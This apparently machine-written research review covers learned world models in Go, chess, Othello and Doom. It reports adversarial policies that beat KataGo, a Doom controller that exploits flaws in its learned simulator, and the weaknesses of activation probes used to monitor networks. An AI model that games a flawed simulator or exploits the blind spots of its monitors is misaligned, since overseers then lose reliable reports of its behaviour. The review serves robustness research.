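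Zahorodnii (2025), in *Improving World Models using Deep Supervision with Linear Probes*, had reported much better results with a similar method. He trained recurrent networks on Flappy Bird, a game in which a bird flies through gaps between pipes. The network receives only distances to the nearest obstacles, compressed to eight numbers, and predicts the next observation. A probe trained at the same time has to recover the bird's height, speed and angle from the network's hidden state:

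$$L_{\text{total}} = L_{\text{pred}} + \lambda\sum_{k,t}\left(W_k r_t-f_{k,t}\right)^2$$

Here $r_t$ is the hidden state at time t, $f_{k,t}$ is the true value of feature k, and $W_k$ holds the probe's weights for that feature. The number λ sets how much the probe's error counts.

The extra term improved prediction as λ rose to 64, the highest value reported. A network trained with the probe predicted about as well as one twice its size trained without it. Training also became more stable. Among networks with 256 hidden units, 62.5% of those trained with the probe finished training without diverging, compared with 10% of those trained without it. Features of the game that the probe was not trained on also became easier to decode.

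The two results conflict less than they seem to. Zahorodnii measured average prediction error without an adversary, so his networks could have improved on average and still failed when an opponent searched for their faults. He also tested how far predictions drifted when the network ran on its own output. The probe reduced the drift while the bird flew between pipes, but not while it passed through a pair, where the game was less predictable.

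The placement of the probe may also matter. In a recurrent network, the hidden state feeds into the next step, so later predictions can immediately use a better record of the bird's speed. In the chess models, the probe reads the last layer, which no later layer or move can use. Earlier layers have to help compute the board, but the objective doesn't require the model to use that board to choose its moves. Applying the joint probe to a middle layer, where Karvonen's edits had the most influence, would test this explanation.

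Balogh and Jelasity conclude that the joint probe has a negligible effect on soundness, but their results from unfamiliar openings suggest a small benefit. After 60 random moves, the model with the joint probe failed less often against all five attacks than the model without it. Its failure rate was 79.7% rather than 86.4% against the oracle, and 34.3% rather than 49.5% against random moves. These gaps are too large to come from the choice of 1,000 openings alone. But each condition has only one trained model, and two training runs with the same method might differ by as much.

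### KataGo's training on cyclic positions

KataGo's developers have trained it on failures that an adversary found, which none of the chess repairs does. Since December 2022, they have started some of its self-play games from positions that already contain cyclic groups, the closed loops of stones that KataGo misjudges. KataGo learns from the results of these games. Their share of all self-play games was 0.08% at first and grew to a few tenths of a percent as online players found more examples.

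The repair worked against the attack it was based on. According to *Adversarial policies in Go*, the network released in May 2023 beat the original cyclic adversary in 94.1% of 2,000 games without any search. Wang and colleagues then trained the adversary further against that network, and it began to win again. Tseng and colleagues did the same with two later networks. Training costs are in GPU-days, the number of days the work would take on one V100 graphics processor:

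| KataGo network | New attack | Further training | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2023 | Cyclic | about 1,155 GPU-days | 47% at 4,096 visits |
| December 2023 | Cyclic | 1,098 GPU-days | 65% at 4,096 visits, 27% at 65,536 |
| December 2023 | Gift | about 1,700 GPU-days | 91% at 512 visits |
| May 2024 | Cyclic | 293 GPU-days | 75% at 4,096 visits, 56% at 65,536 |

Each attack started from an existing adversary. Including the training of that adversary, each attack took between 6% and 13% as much computation as training the KataGo network it beat.

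In the *gift attack*, which involves no cyclic group, KataGo needlessly lets the adversary capture two stones and then needs to capture one back. A rule against repeating an earlier board position forbids the recapture, so one of the adversary's dead groups comes back to life. KataGo's input marks the moves that this rule forbids, and the sacrifice would gain nothing even without the rule. After the researchers reported the attack, KataGo's developer found that older networks also misjudged these positions. The fault had probably always been there, and training on cyclic groups had not removed it.

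In February 2024, he added positions from both December attacks to the training data. By May, the cyclic adversary's win rate at 4,096 visits had dropped from 65% to 3%, and the gift adversary lost all 200 of its games. Tseng and colleagues then trained the last adversary in the table, which captures a larger and more elongated ring. Its win rate was still rising when they ended its training.

The repairs did make KataGo harder to beat, since the original adversary had won 72% of its games against the undefended network even at ten million visits. The attacks may also have become narrower. The cyclic adversary trained against the December network built nearly the same shape inside the ring every time, while the original adversary varied the shape. *Beyond the Board*, a summary by FAR.AI, the research institute behind the study, calls the December network's defences incomplete but the attacks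 harder to execute.

In May 2024, KataGo also began releasing larger and stronger networks, which Tseng and colleagues did not attack. There appears to be no published attack on these or later networks, so it is unknown whether they have the same weakness.

### Nine rounds of attack and defence

Many rounds of repair might eventually stop the attacks that still work after one round. Tseng and colleagues tried this with the undefended KataGo network from June 2022. In each round, they trained the network against the latest adversary, then trained the adversary against the repaired network. The network played 18% of its training games against the adversary and the rest against itself, to preserve its general strength.

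| Round | Cost of defence (GPU-days) | Cost of attack (GPU-days) | Most visits the attack trained against |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 61 | 238 | 1,024 |
| 2 | 16 | 439 | 1,024 |
| 3 | 10 | 273 | 256 |
| 4 | 8 | 1,195 | 256 |
| 5 | 12 | 862 | 32 |
| 6 | 38 | 304 | 16 |
| 7 | 20 | 491 | 64 |
| 8 | 32 | 308 | 16 |
| 9 | 85 | 1,005 | 512 |

Defence took 282 GPU-days over the nine rounds, compared with 5,114 for the attacks. Each repaired network soon won more than 95% of its games at 256 visits against the adversary it was training on, and it also beat earlier adversaries. However, it seldom won every game, even against an opponent that novices can beat.

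The last adversary still won 59% of games against the final network at 4,096 visits and 42% at 65,536. Training this adversary and all its predecessors took 26% as much compute as training the network. The repairs also appear to have weakened the network's ordinary play, since the original KataGo won 66% of games against it when both used 4,096 visits.

Every adversary in the series captured a ring, but they built different groups inside it. The second made a very large group, the fourth to sixth made small ones, and the last made a diamond of a few stones. A person who understands one of these attacks can defend against all of them by capturing the inner group first. The network had to learn each variation almost separately, so it seems to have learned to recognise particular rings instead of the general fact that a ring can be captured.

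Tseng and colleagues also attacked the final network with two adversaries that had not taken part in the earlier rounds. When the network played at 512 visits, one adversary won 81% of games, using less than 5% of the network's computation, and the other won 91%. At 4,096 visits, they won only 4% and 5%. *Iterated adversarial training*, a page on the project's website, concludes from the first of these attacks that the network is easy to attack unless it searches extensively.

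They also replaced the network's architecture with a vision transformer, which had the same weakness. Adapting the original adversary to beat the transformer took about 410 GPU-days, compared with 563 to train the transformer itself. *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (2024) tests a hybrid of convolution and attention. Tseng and colleagues describe such a hybrid as more robust on a set of cyclic positions but still vulnerable.

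### Why another attack can still succeed

Training on a failure changes the network's output in that position and in others it processes similarly. How far the repair spreads depends on what the network learns from the examples. One set of rings would be enough to correct its evaluation of all rings if it learned to evaluate any group correctly, but if it learns only to recognise the rings it has seen, it keeps using the old evaluation everywhere else. Both kinds of learning produce the same result against the old adversary, because that adversary keeps building the rings that are now in the training data.

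A perfect score against a known attack therefore has a limited meaning. When the gift adversary lost 200 games out of 200, this showed with 95% confidence that its true win rate was below about 1.5%:

$$1-0.05^{1/200}\approx 0.015$$

The calculation assumes that future games come from the same adversary, so it puts no limit on the win rate of an adversary that has learned to play differently. The old cyclic adversary won 3% of its games against the May 2024 network at 4,096 visits, but a new adversary trained for 293 GPU-days won 75% at the same setting.

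Repeated repair could still succeed if each round greatly increased the computation needed for the next attack. Tseng and colleagues define a program's *training-compute robustness* as the least computation needed to train an adversary that beats it in a given share of games while using no more search than the program does. If that minimum grew tenfold with each round, after a few rounds almost no one would have the computing power to train such an adversary.

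In the published figures, the compute used to train the adversary rises somewhat across rounds, but not steadily. In the first round, the adversary advanced to a network using 1,024 visits after 238 GPU-days. In the fifth, it reached only 32 visits after 862 GPU-days. In the ninth, it reached 512 visits after 1,005 GPU-days and could also beat all the earlier networks. The weak attacks in between had probably got stuck on a poor strategy. The figures are also hard to compare because the researchers changed their training settings along the way and cut several rounds short to save computation.

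On KataGo's official networks, the compute used to train the attack further fell from 1,098 GPU-days for the earlier network to 293 for the later one. Tseng and colleagues attribute the drop mainly to the earlier attack's slow training schedule, so it isn't evidence that the later network was weaker. It is still some evidence against a steep rise in the compute needed to attack newer networks.

The best evidence for a lasting repair is that the two new adversaries stopped improving against the ninth-round network and won almost no games at 4,096 visits. But the original cyclic adversary had also made little progress for several hundred GPU-days before it suddenly found a strategy that worked at high visit counts. A stalled attack may mean that few failures remain, or that the training run started from a point that made them hard to find.

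A more informative test would keep some kinds of failure out of training. Researchers could train a Go program on rings with small inner groups and then attack it with large ones, or train a chess model on games won by the illegal-move oracle and test it with a different attack from new openings. If the program resisted attacks absent from its training, and independent teams needed far more computation to beat it after each round, training would probably have fixed the general fault. Even then, the measured computation would only be an upper limit on the minimum needed to beat the program, because an untried attack might need less.

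## What a wrong internal board does to systems that rely on it

The chess and Go programs failed because an opponent searched for their faults, but a planner can run into such faults without an opponent. A planner is a program that uses a model to predict the result of each possible action and then takes the action with the best prediction. It therefore often picks an action whose value the model overestimates.

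Suppose a planner has ten actions, and the model is right about the chance of winning after nine of them:

| | A | B | C | D | E | F | G | H | I | J |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True chance | 0.60 | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.10 |
| Model's estimate | 0.60 | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.70 |

The model's average error is only 0.06, but because it overrates J, the planner picks J every time and wins 10% of its games instead of 60%. A player who chose at random would pick J one time in ten. Underestimates do less harm. If the model rated J at 0, the planner would play the same move as if J were rated correctly. If the model rated only A wrongly, at 0.30, the planner would play B or C and its win rate would fall by five percentage points.

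Let q(a) be the true value of action a and ε(a) the model's error. The planner chooses

$$\hat a=\arg\max_a\,[\,q(a)+\varepsilon(a)\,]$$

The adversaries in the chess experiments looked only for errors. A planner also favours actions that really are good, so an overestimate misleads it only when the error is larger than the action's true disadvantage. J misleads the planner because its error of 0.60 exceeds its true disadvantage of 0.50.

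Small errors can have the same effect when there are many actions. Suppose all the actions are equally good and the model's errors are independent and normally distributed, with mean zero and standard deviation σ. The highest of ten estimates is then too high by about 1.54σ on average, and the highest of 1,000 by about 3.24σ.

In Othello, a disc in a corner can never flip, so corners are valuable. Suppose a planner used a network like Othello-GPT to predict which moves will be legal later in the game. If one wrong disc on the network's internal board made a corner move look legal, the planner would steer towards a position where that move is actually illegal.

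### A policy trained inside a learned simulator

*World Models* (Ha and Schmidhuber, 2018) gave an early demonstration with a scenario from the video game Doom, in which the player has to dodge fireballs shot by monsters across a room. The score is the number of time steps the player survives, up to 2,100 (about a minute), and an average of 750 counts as solving the task.

They recorded 10,000 games of random play and trained one network to compress each frame into 64 numbers. They then trained a recurrent network to predict the next compressed frame and whether the player would die, which gave them a simulator of the game. They trained a small controller inside the simulator, using an evolutionary method to search for the weights that gave the longest survival, and then tested it in the real game.

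In early experiments, the controller found a way of moving that kept the simulated monsters from firing at all in some games. When a fireball began to form, the controller could make it disappear by moving, which is impossible in the real game. The simulator had learned from random play, so its predictions could be wrong for movements that were rare in that play. The controller also received the recurrent network's hidden state as an input, which Ha and Schmidhuber compare to giving a player access to the game engine's memory.

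To make such exploits harder to find, they added randomness. The recurrent network outputs a probability distribution over possible next frames, and the simulator draws one of them. A *temperature* setting controls how random the draw is. The table gives average scores for controllers trained at different temperatures, with the variation between games after the ± sign:

| Temperature | Score in the simulator | Score in the real game |
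|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2,086 ± 140 | 193 ± 58 |
| 0.50 | 2,060 ± 277 | 196 ± 50 |
| 1.00 | 1,145 ± 690 | 868 ± 511 |
| 1.15 | 918 ± 546 | 1,092 ± 556 |
| 1.30 | 732 ± 269 | 753 ± 139 |
| Random play | – | 210 ± 108 |

At the two lowest temperatures, the controllers were nearly perfect in the simulator and no better than random play in the real game. Raising the temperature to 1.15 cut the simulator score by more than half but increased the real score more than fivefold.

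Randomness helps because an exploit depends on the simulator responding to a movement in a particular way. If the response varies, the exploit often fails, and a controller that can dodge fireballs survives longer. Too much randomness makes the simulated game so hard that the controller learns less, as the drop at 1.30 suggests.

The evidence that the controller learned to exploit the simulator comes from its observed movements, not from the first row of the table. At a temperature of 0.10, the simulator never switches from a future without fireballs to one with them, so the monsters don't fire whatever the controller does. Almost any policy would get a near-perfect score, and the controller cannot learn to dodge. The same fault may explain the almost identical scores at 0.50.

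The simulator score falls with every increase in temperature, so Ha and Schmidhuber needed the real game to find the best setting. For harder tasks, they propose alternating between the real game and the simulator by running the controller in the game, retraining the simulator on the new recordings, and training the controller again. KataGo's developers used a similar method when they added cyclic positions to its training, but new attacks still succeeded.

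### MuZero's learned rules

AlphaZero uses the real rules of the game to work out the positions in its search. Its successor MuZero, which *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (2019) introduced, learns a replacement for them. It has three parts:

$$s^{(0)}=h(o),\qquad (r^{(k+1)},s^{(k+1)})=g(s^{(k)},a_k),\qquad (p^{(k)},v^{(k)})=f(s^{(k)})$$

The function h turns the observed board into a hidden state. For each action that the search considers, g predicts a reward and the next hidden state, and f predicts a policy and a value from that state. Training compares the predicted rewards, policies and values with those from recorded games. It never compares the hidden state with the board, so a hidden state that left out a stone would not increase the training loss as long as the predictions stayed accurate.

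MuZero matched AlphaZero's superhuman play in Go, chess and shogi while using an approximate model. This is the strongest evidence that such a model can be good enough.

He, Moerland and colleagues (2023), in *What model does MuZero learn?*, measured how approximate the model is. They trained MuZero on three tasks without an opponent: balancing a pole on a cart, landing a spacecraft, and the Atari game Breakout. They then compared the true reward from a sequence of h actions with the reward that the model predicted:

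$$\left|\sum_{k=0}^{h-1}\gamma^k r_{t+k}-\sum_{k=0}^{h-1}\gamma^k u_t^{k}\right|$$

Here r is the true reward at each step, u is the predicted reward, and γ is a factor slightly below 1 that gives later rewards less weight. The error was close to zero for short sequences of actions and grew with their length, even for actions that MuZero would choose. It was also larger for sequences that MuZero was unlikely to choose.

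To find out how much the model contributes to planning, He and colleagues replaced the value network's estimates with the results of random play inside the model. They also removed the policy's guidance, so the search treated all actions alike. This search failed completely in the spacecraft task and Breakout. It worked to some extent in the pole task, but much worse than the same search with the true rules. When the policy guided the search again, planning beat the policy alone in the pole and spacecraft tasks, though by much less than planning with the true rules did. It did not beat the policy alone in Breakout.

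The policy therefore saves time and can also keep the search away from actions whose value the model overestimates. Like the search that KataGo's adversary used, MuZero's search favours actions that its policy considers likely. In the ten-action example, a policy that gave J a probability of 0.001 would make the search unlikely to try J, and the overestimate would do no harm. He and colleagues confirmed in the pole task that the model was more accurate along the paths the search explored with the policy than along those it explored without it.

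This protection also makes the search miss good strategies to which the policy assigns low probability. In the pole and spacecraft tasks, models from early in training made large errors when evaluating the better policies that MuZero learned later. A deeper search with such a model would not reliably find those policies.

### Decoded boards and averaged errors

In *Demystifying MuZero Planning*, Guei, Ju and colleagues (2024) trained MuZero on two board games, 9×9 Go and Gomoku, where a player wins by placing five stones in a row, and on three Atari games. For each game, they also trained an extra network, a decoder, to reconstruct the observed board or screen from MuZero's hidden state.

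In Go and Gomoku, the decoded boards stayed accurate for a few predicted moves but were blurred after 20. They were also less accurate for positions from early training games, which were unlike the games the trained program played. The Atari predictions got worse faster, especially beyond the five steps the model predicted in training.

The search also reached positions that cannot exist. One Gomoku search considered placing a stone on an occupied point and continuing after a player had won. The decoded boards for these positions were blurred, but the values of positions after a win stayed accurate for about ten further moves, so the model retained information about who had won after it had lost information about where the stones were.

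Guei and colleagues explain MuZero's strength partly by averaging. The search judges a move by the average value of the positions it has examined after that move. If μ is the move's true value and δ the error in each of n predictions, the average is

$$\bar X=\mu+\frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n}\delta_t$$

In Go, the predicted values were sometimes too high and sometimes too low, so their average was much more accurate than a single prediction many moves ahead. If 16 predictions have independent errors with a standard deviation of 0.20, the error of their average has a standard deviation of 0.05. But if all 16 are too high by 0.20, so is the average. In Pong, averaging made almost no difference, which Guei and colleagues attribute to errors that are consistently in the same direction.

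KataGo's error about cyclic groups is also consistent. It recurs in most positions that still contain the ring, so averaging the evaluations of those positions does not remove it.

Searching more positions improved play in Go and Gomoku and made no difference in Pong, where the program was already close to a perfect score. In Breakout and Ms. Pacman, play got worse when the program searched more than a few thousand positions per move. A larger search looks further ahead, where this model is less accurate, and gives the planner more overestimates to choose from.

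Unlike the Doom controller, which learned entirely inside its simulator, MuZero also starts each new search from the real board, so errors in one search do not carry over to the next.

These studies explain how MuZero can play well with an inaccurate model, but neither trained an adversary against it. Guei and colleagues suggest using their decoder to find hidden states that MuZero handles badly, then attacking it there. They trained the decoder together with MuZero, which encouraged the hidden state to retain the board, so the original MuZero may retain less of it. KataGo searches with the true rules and still lost to adversaries that exploited its evaluation. An adversary could exploit MuZero's learned rules as well as its evaluation, though nobody appears to have tested whether this makes MuZero easier to beat.

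### Language models that follow a chess game

A general-purpose language model given only a list of moves must work out the position itself. In *Tracking World States with Language Models*, Harang, Naradowsky and colleagues (2025) tested how well GPT-4o does this. They cut off 10,000 games from the chess site Lichess after 5 to 50 moves and asked the model to write out each position in a standard notation.

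They scored each answer by what a player could do from it. Let S be the true position and S̃ the one that the model wrote down. The score is

$$p_m(S,\tilde S)=\Pr(\text{random } m\text{-move sequence legal from } \tilde S \text{ is also legal from } S)$$

Counting correct squares can be misleading. If the model left out a king but got everything else right, 63 of the 64 squares would be correct, but the position would be illegal in chess.

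For sequences of four moves, the average score fell from about 0.6 in the shortest games to 0.015 in the longest. The measure is severe, since an answer with every piece in place but the wrong player to move would score zero. If each move had the same chance of being legal, a score of 0.015 would correspond to about a 35% chance per move.

Harang and colleagues also report that the probability of a legal next move stays near one. That probability is hard to reconcile with 0.35 unless it refers to moves that GPT-4o chose itself. If so, GPT-4o could keep making legal moves after failing to write down the position, just as a probe and a model's output can disagree. Harang and colleagues caution that the results depend heavily on how the prompt is worded, and that a failed reconstruction does not prove that the model had lost track of the game.

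GPT-4o dates from 2024, and no one appears to have published a repeat of this test on 2026 models. The closest evidence is *Hallucinations on the Board*, a 2026 study that classified the factual errors language models make when they comment on chess games. Open-weight models often put pieces on the wrong squares or suggested illegal moves. GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7 largely avoided such mistakes about the current position, but their descriptions of how play might continue became inconsistent after several moves. Tools that checked legal moves and looked up the board removed most of the basic errors, leaving mainly mistakes about tactics.

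These continuations are a form of planning, since the model has to update its internal board for moves that nobody has played. The errors appear several moves ahead, as they do in MuZero's predictions.

The *Sakana Fugu Technical Report* (2026) shows four games in which Fugu, a system from Sakana AI, played through to checkmate without seeing a board or a list of legal moves. One opponent was the engine Stockfish, set to expert human level. The developers selected these games as illustrations, so the games show that such play is possible but not how often it succeeds.

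Other chess tests are less informative about how well models track the board. *Game Arena* (2026) gives models the current position at every turn, so they don't have to work it out from the moves. In *LLM CHESS* (2025), 54 of 76 models had games that ended abnormally, but most of these failures came from replies that misused the game's commands, not from illegal moves. Some models chose an illegal move even when given a list of legal ones. Liu, He and colleagues (2026), in *ChessArena*, found that illegal moves became much more common without such a list. This could be because the models lost track of the position or because they had difficulty applying the rules.

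A model can identify where the pieces are and still evaluate the position poorly. On the question set *ChessQA* (2025), GPT-5 with extended reasoning correctly answered 97% of questions about the game's structure but only 40% of those about evaluating a position, where guessing would score 20%.

### Which uses a rare fault threatens

A rare fault barely affects average predictions on familiar data, so Othello-GPT's rare illegal moves make almost no difference to a program that only has to predict likely moves in games of the same kind. *Chess-World-Model* illustrates how much the effect of a fault depends on the games. On human games, its networks' accuracy mostly stopped improving at about 18 million parameters. On random games of the same lengths, types of network still differed clearly at about 43 million, the largest size tested.

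Planning is more exposed to model errors because the planner examines many positions and acts on the best estimate. If a model misjudges one position in 10,000, a planner that examines 10,000 independent positions before a move will probably encounter at least one error. Most such errors will not change its choice because they are underestimates or are too small. The risk is greatest when the planner searches freely, as in He and colleagues' experiments, or learns entirely inside the model, as the Doom controller did.

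Systems that play against opponents are the most vulnerable, because an opponent can seek out the same fault in every game. The taxi models' failures after random detours suggest that an opponent can trigger a fault without knowing where it is. Ordinary opponents may still miss a fault for years. For example, large rings are rare in Go, and KataGo had been superhuman for some time before an adversary learned to build them.

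A rare fault is also a problem for anyone who reads a network's activations to monitor it. Suppose a monitor compares the decoded board with the true board and raises an alarm whenever they differ. If the internal board is wrong in one position in 10,000, and the probe misreads a correct board in one position in 100, about 99% of the alarms will be false. One in 100 is an optimistic error rate for a probe that has to read all 64 squares correctly.

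If the true board is unknown, the monitor has nothing to compare the decoded board with, and a wrong board can look as plausible as a right one. The probe may also be least reliable in the positions where the network fails, because both learned from ordinary games. KataGo's estimate of its chance of winning would have given little warning too, since in most of the cyclic games it fell sharply only just before the capture.
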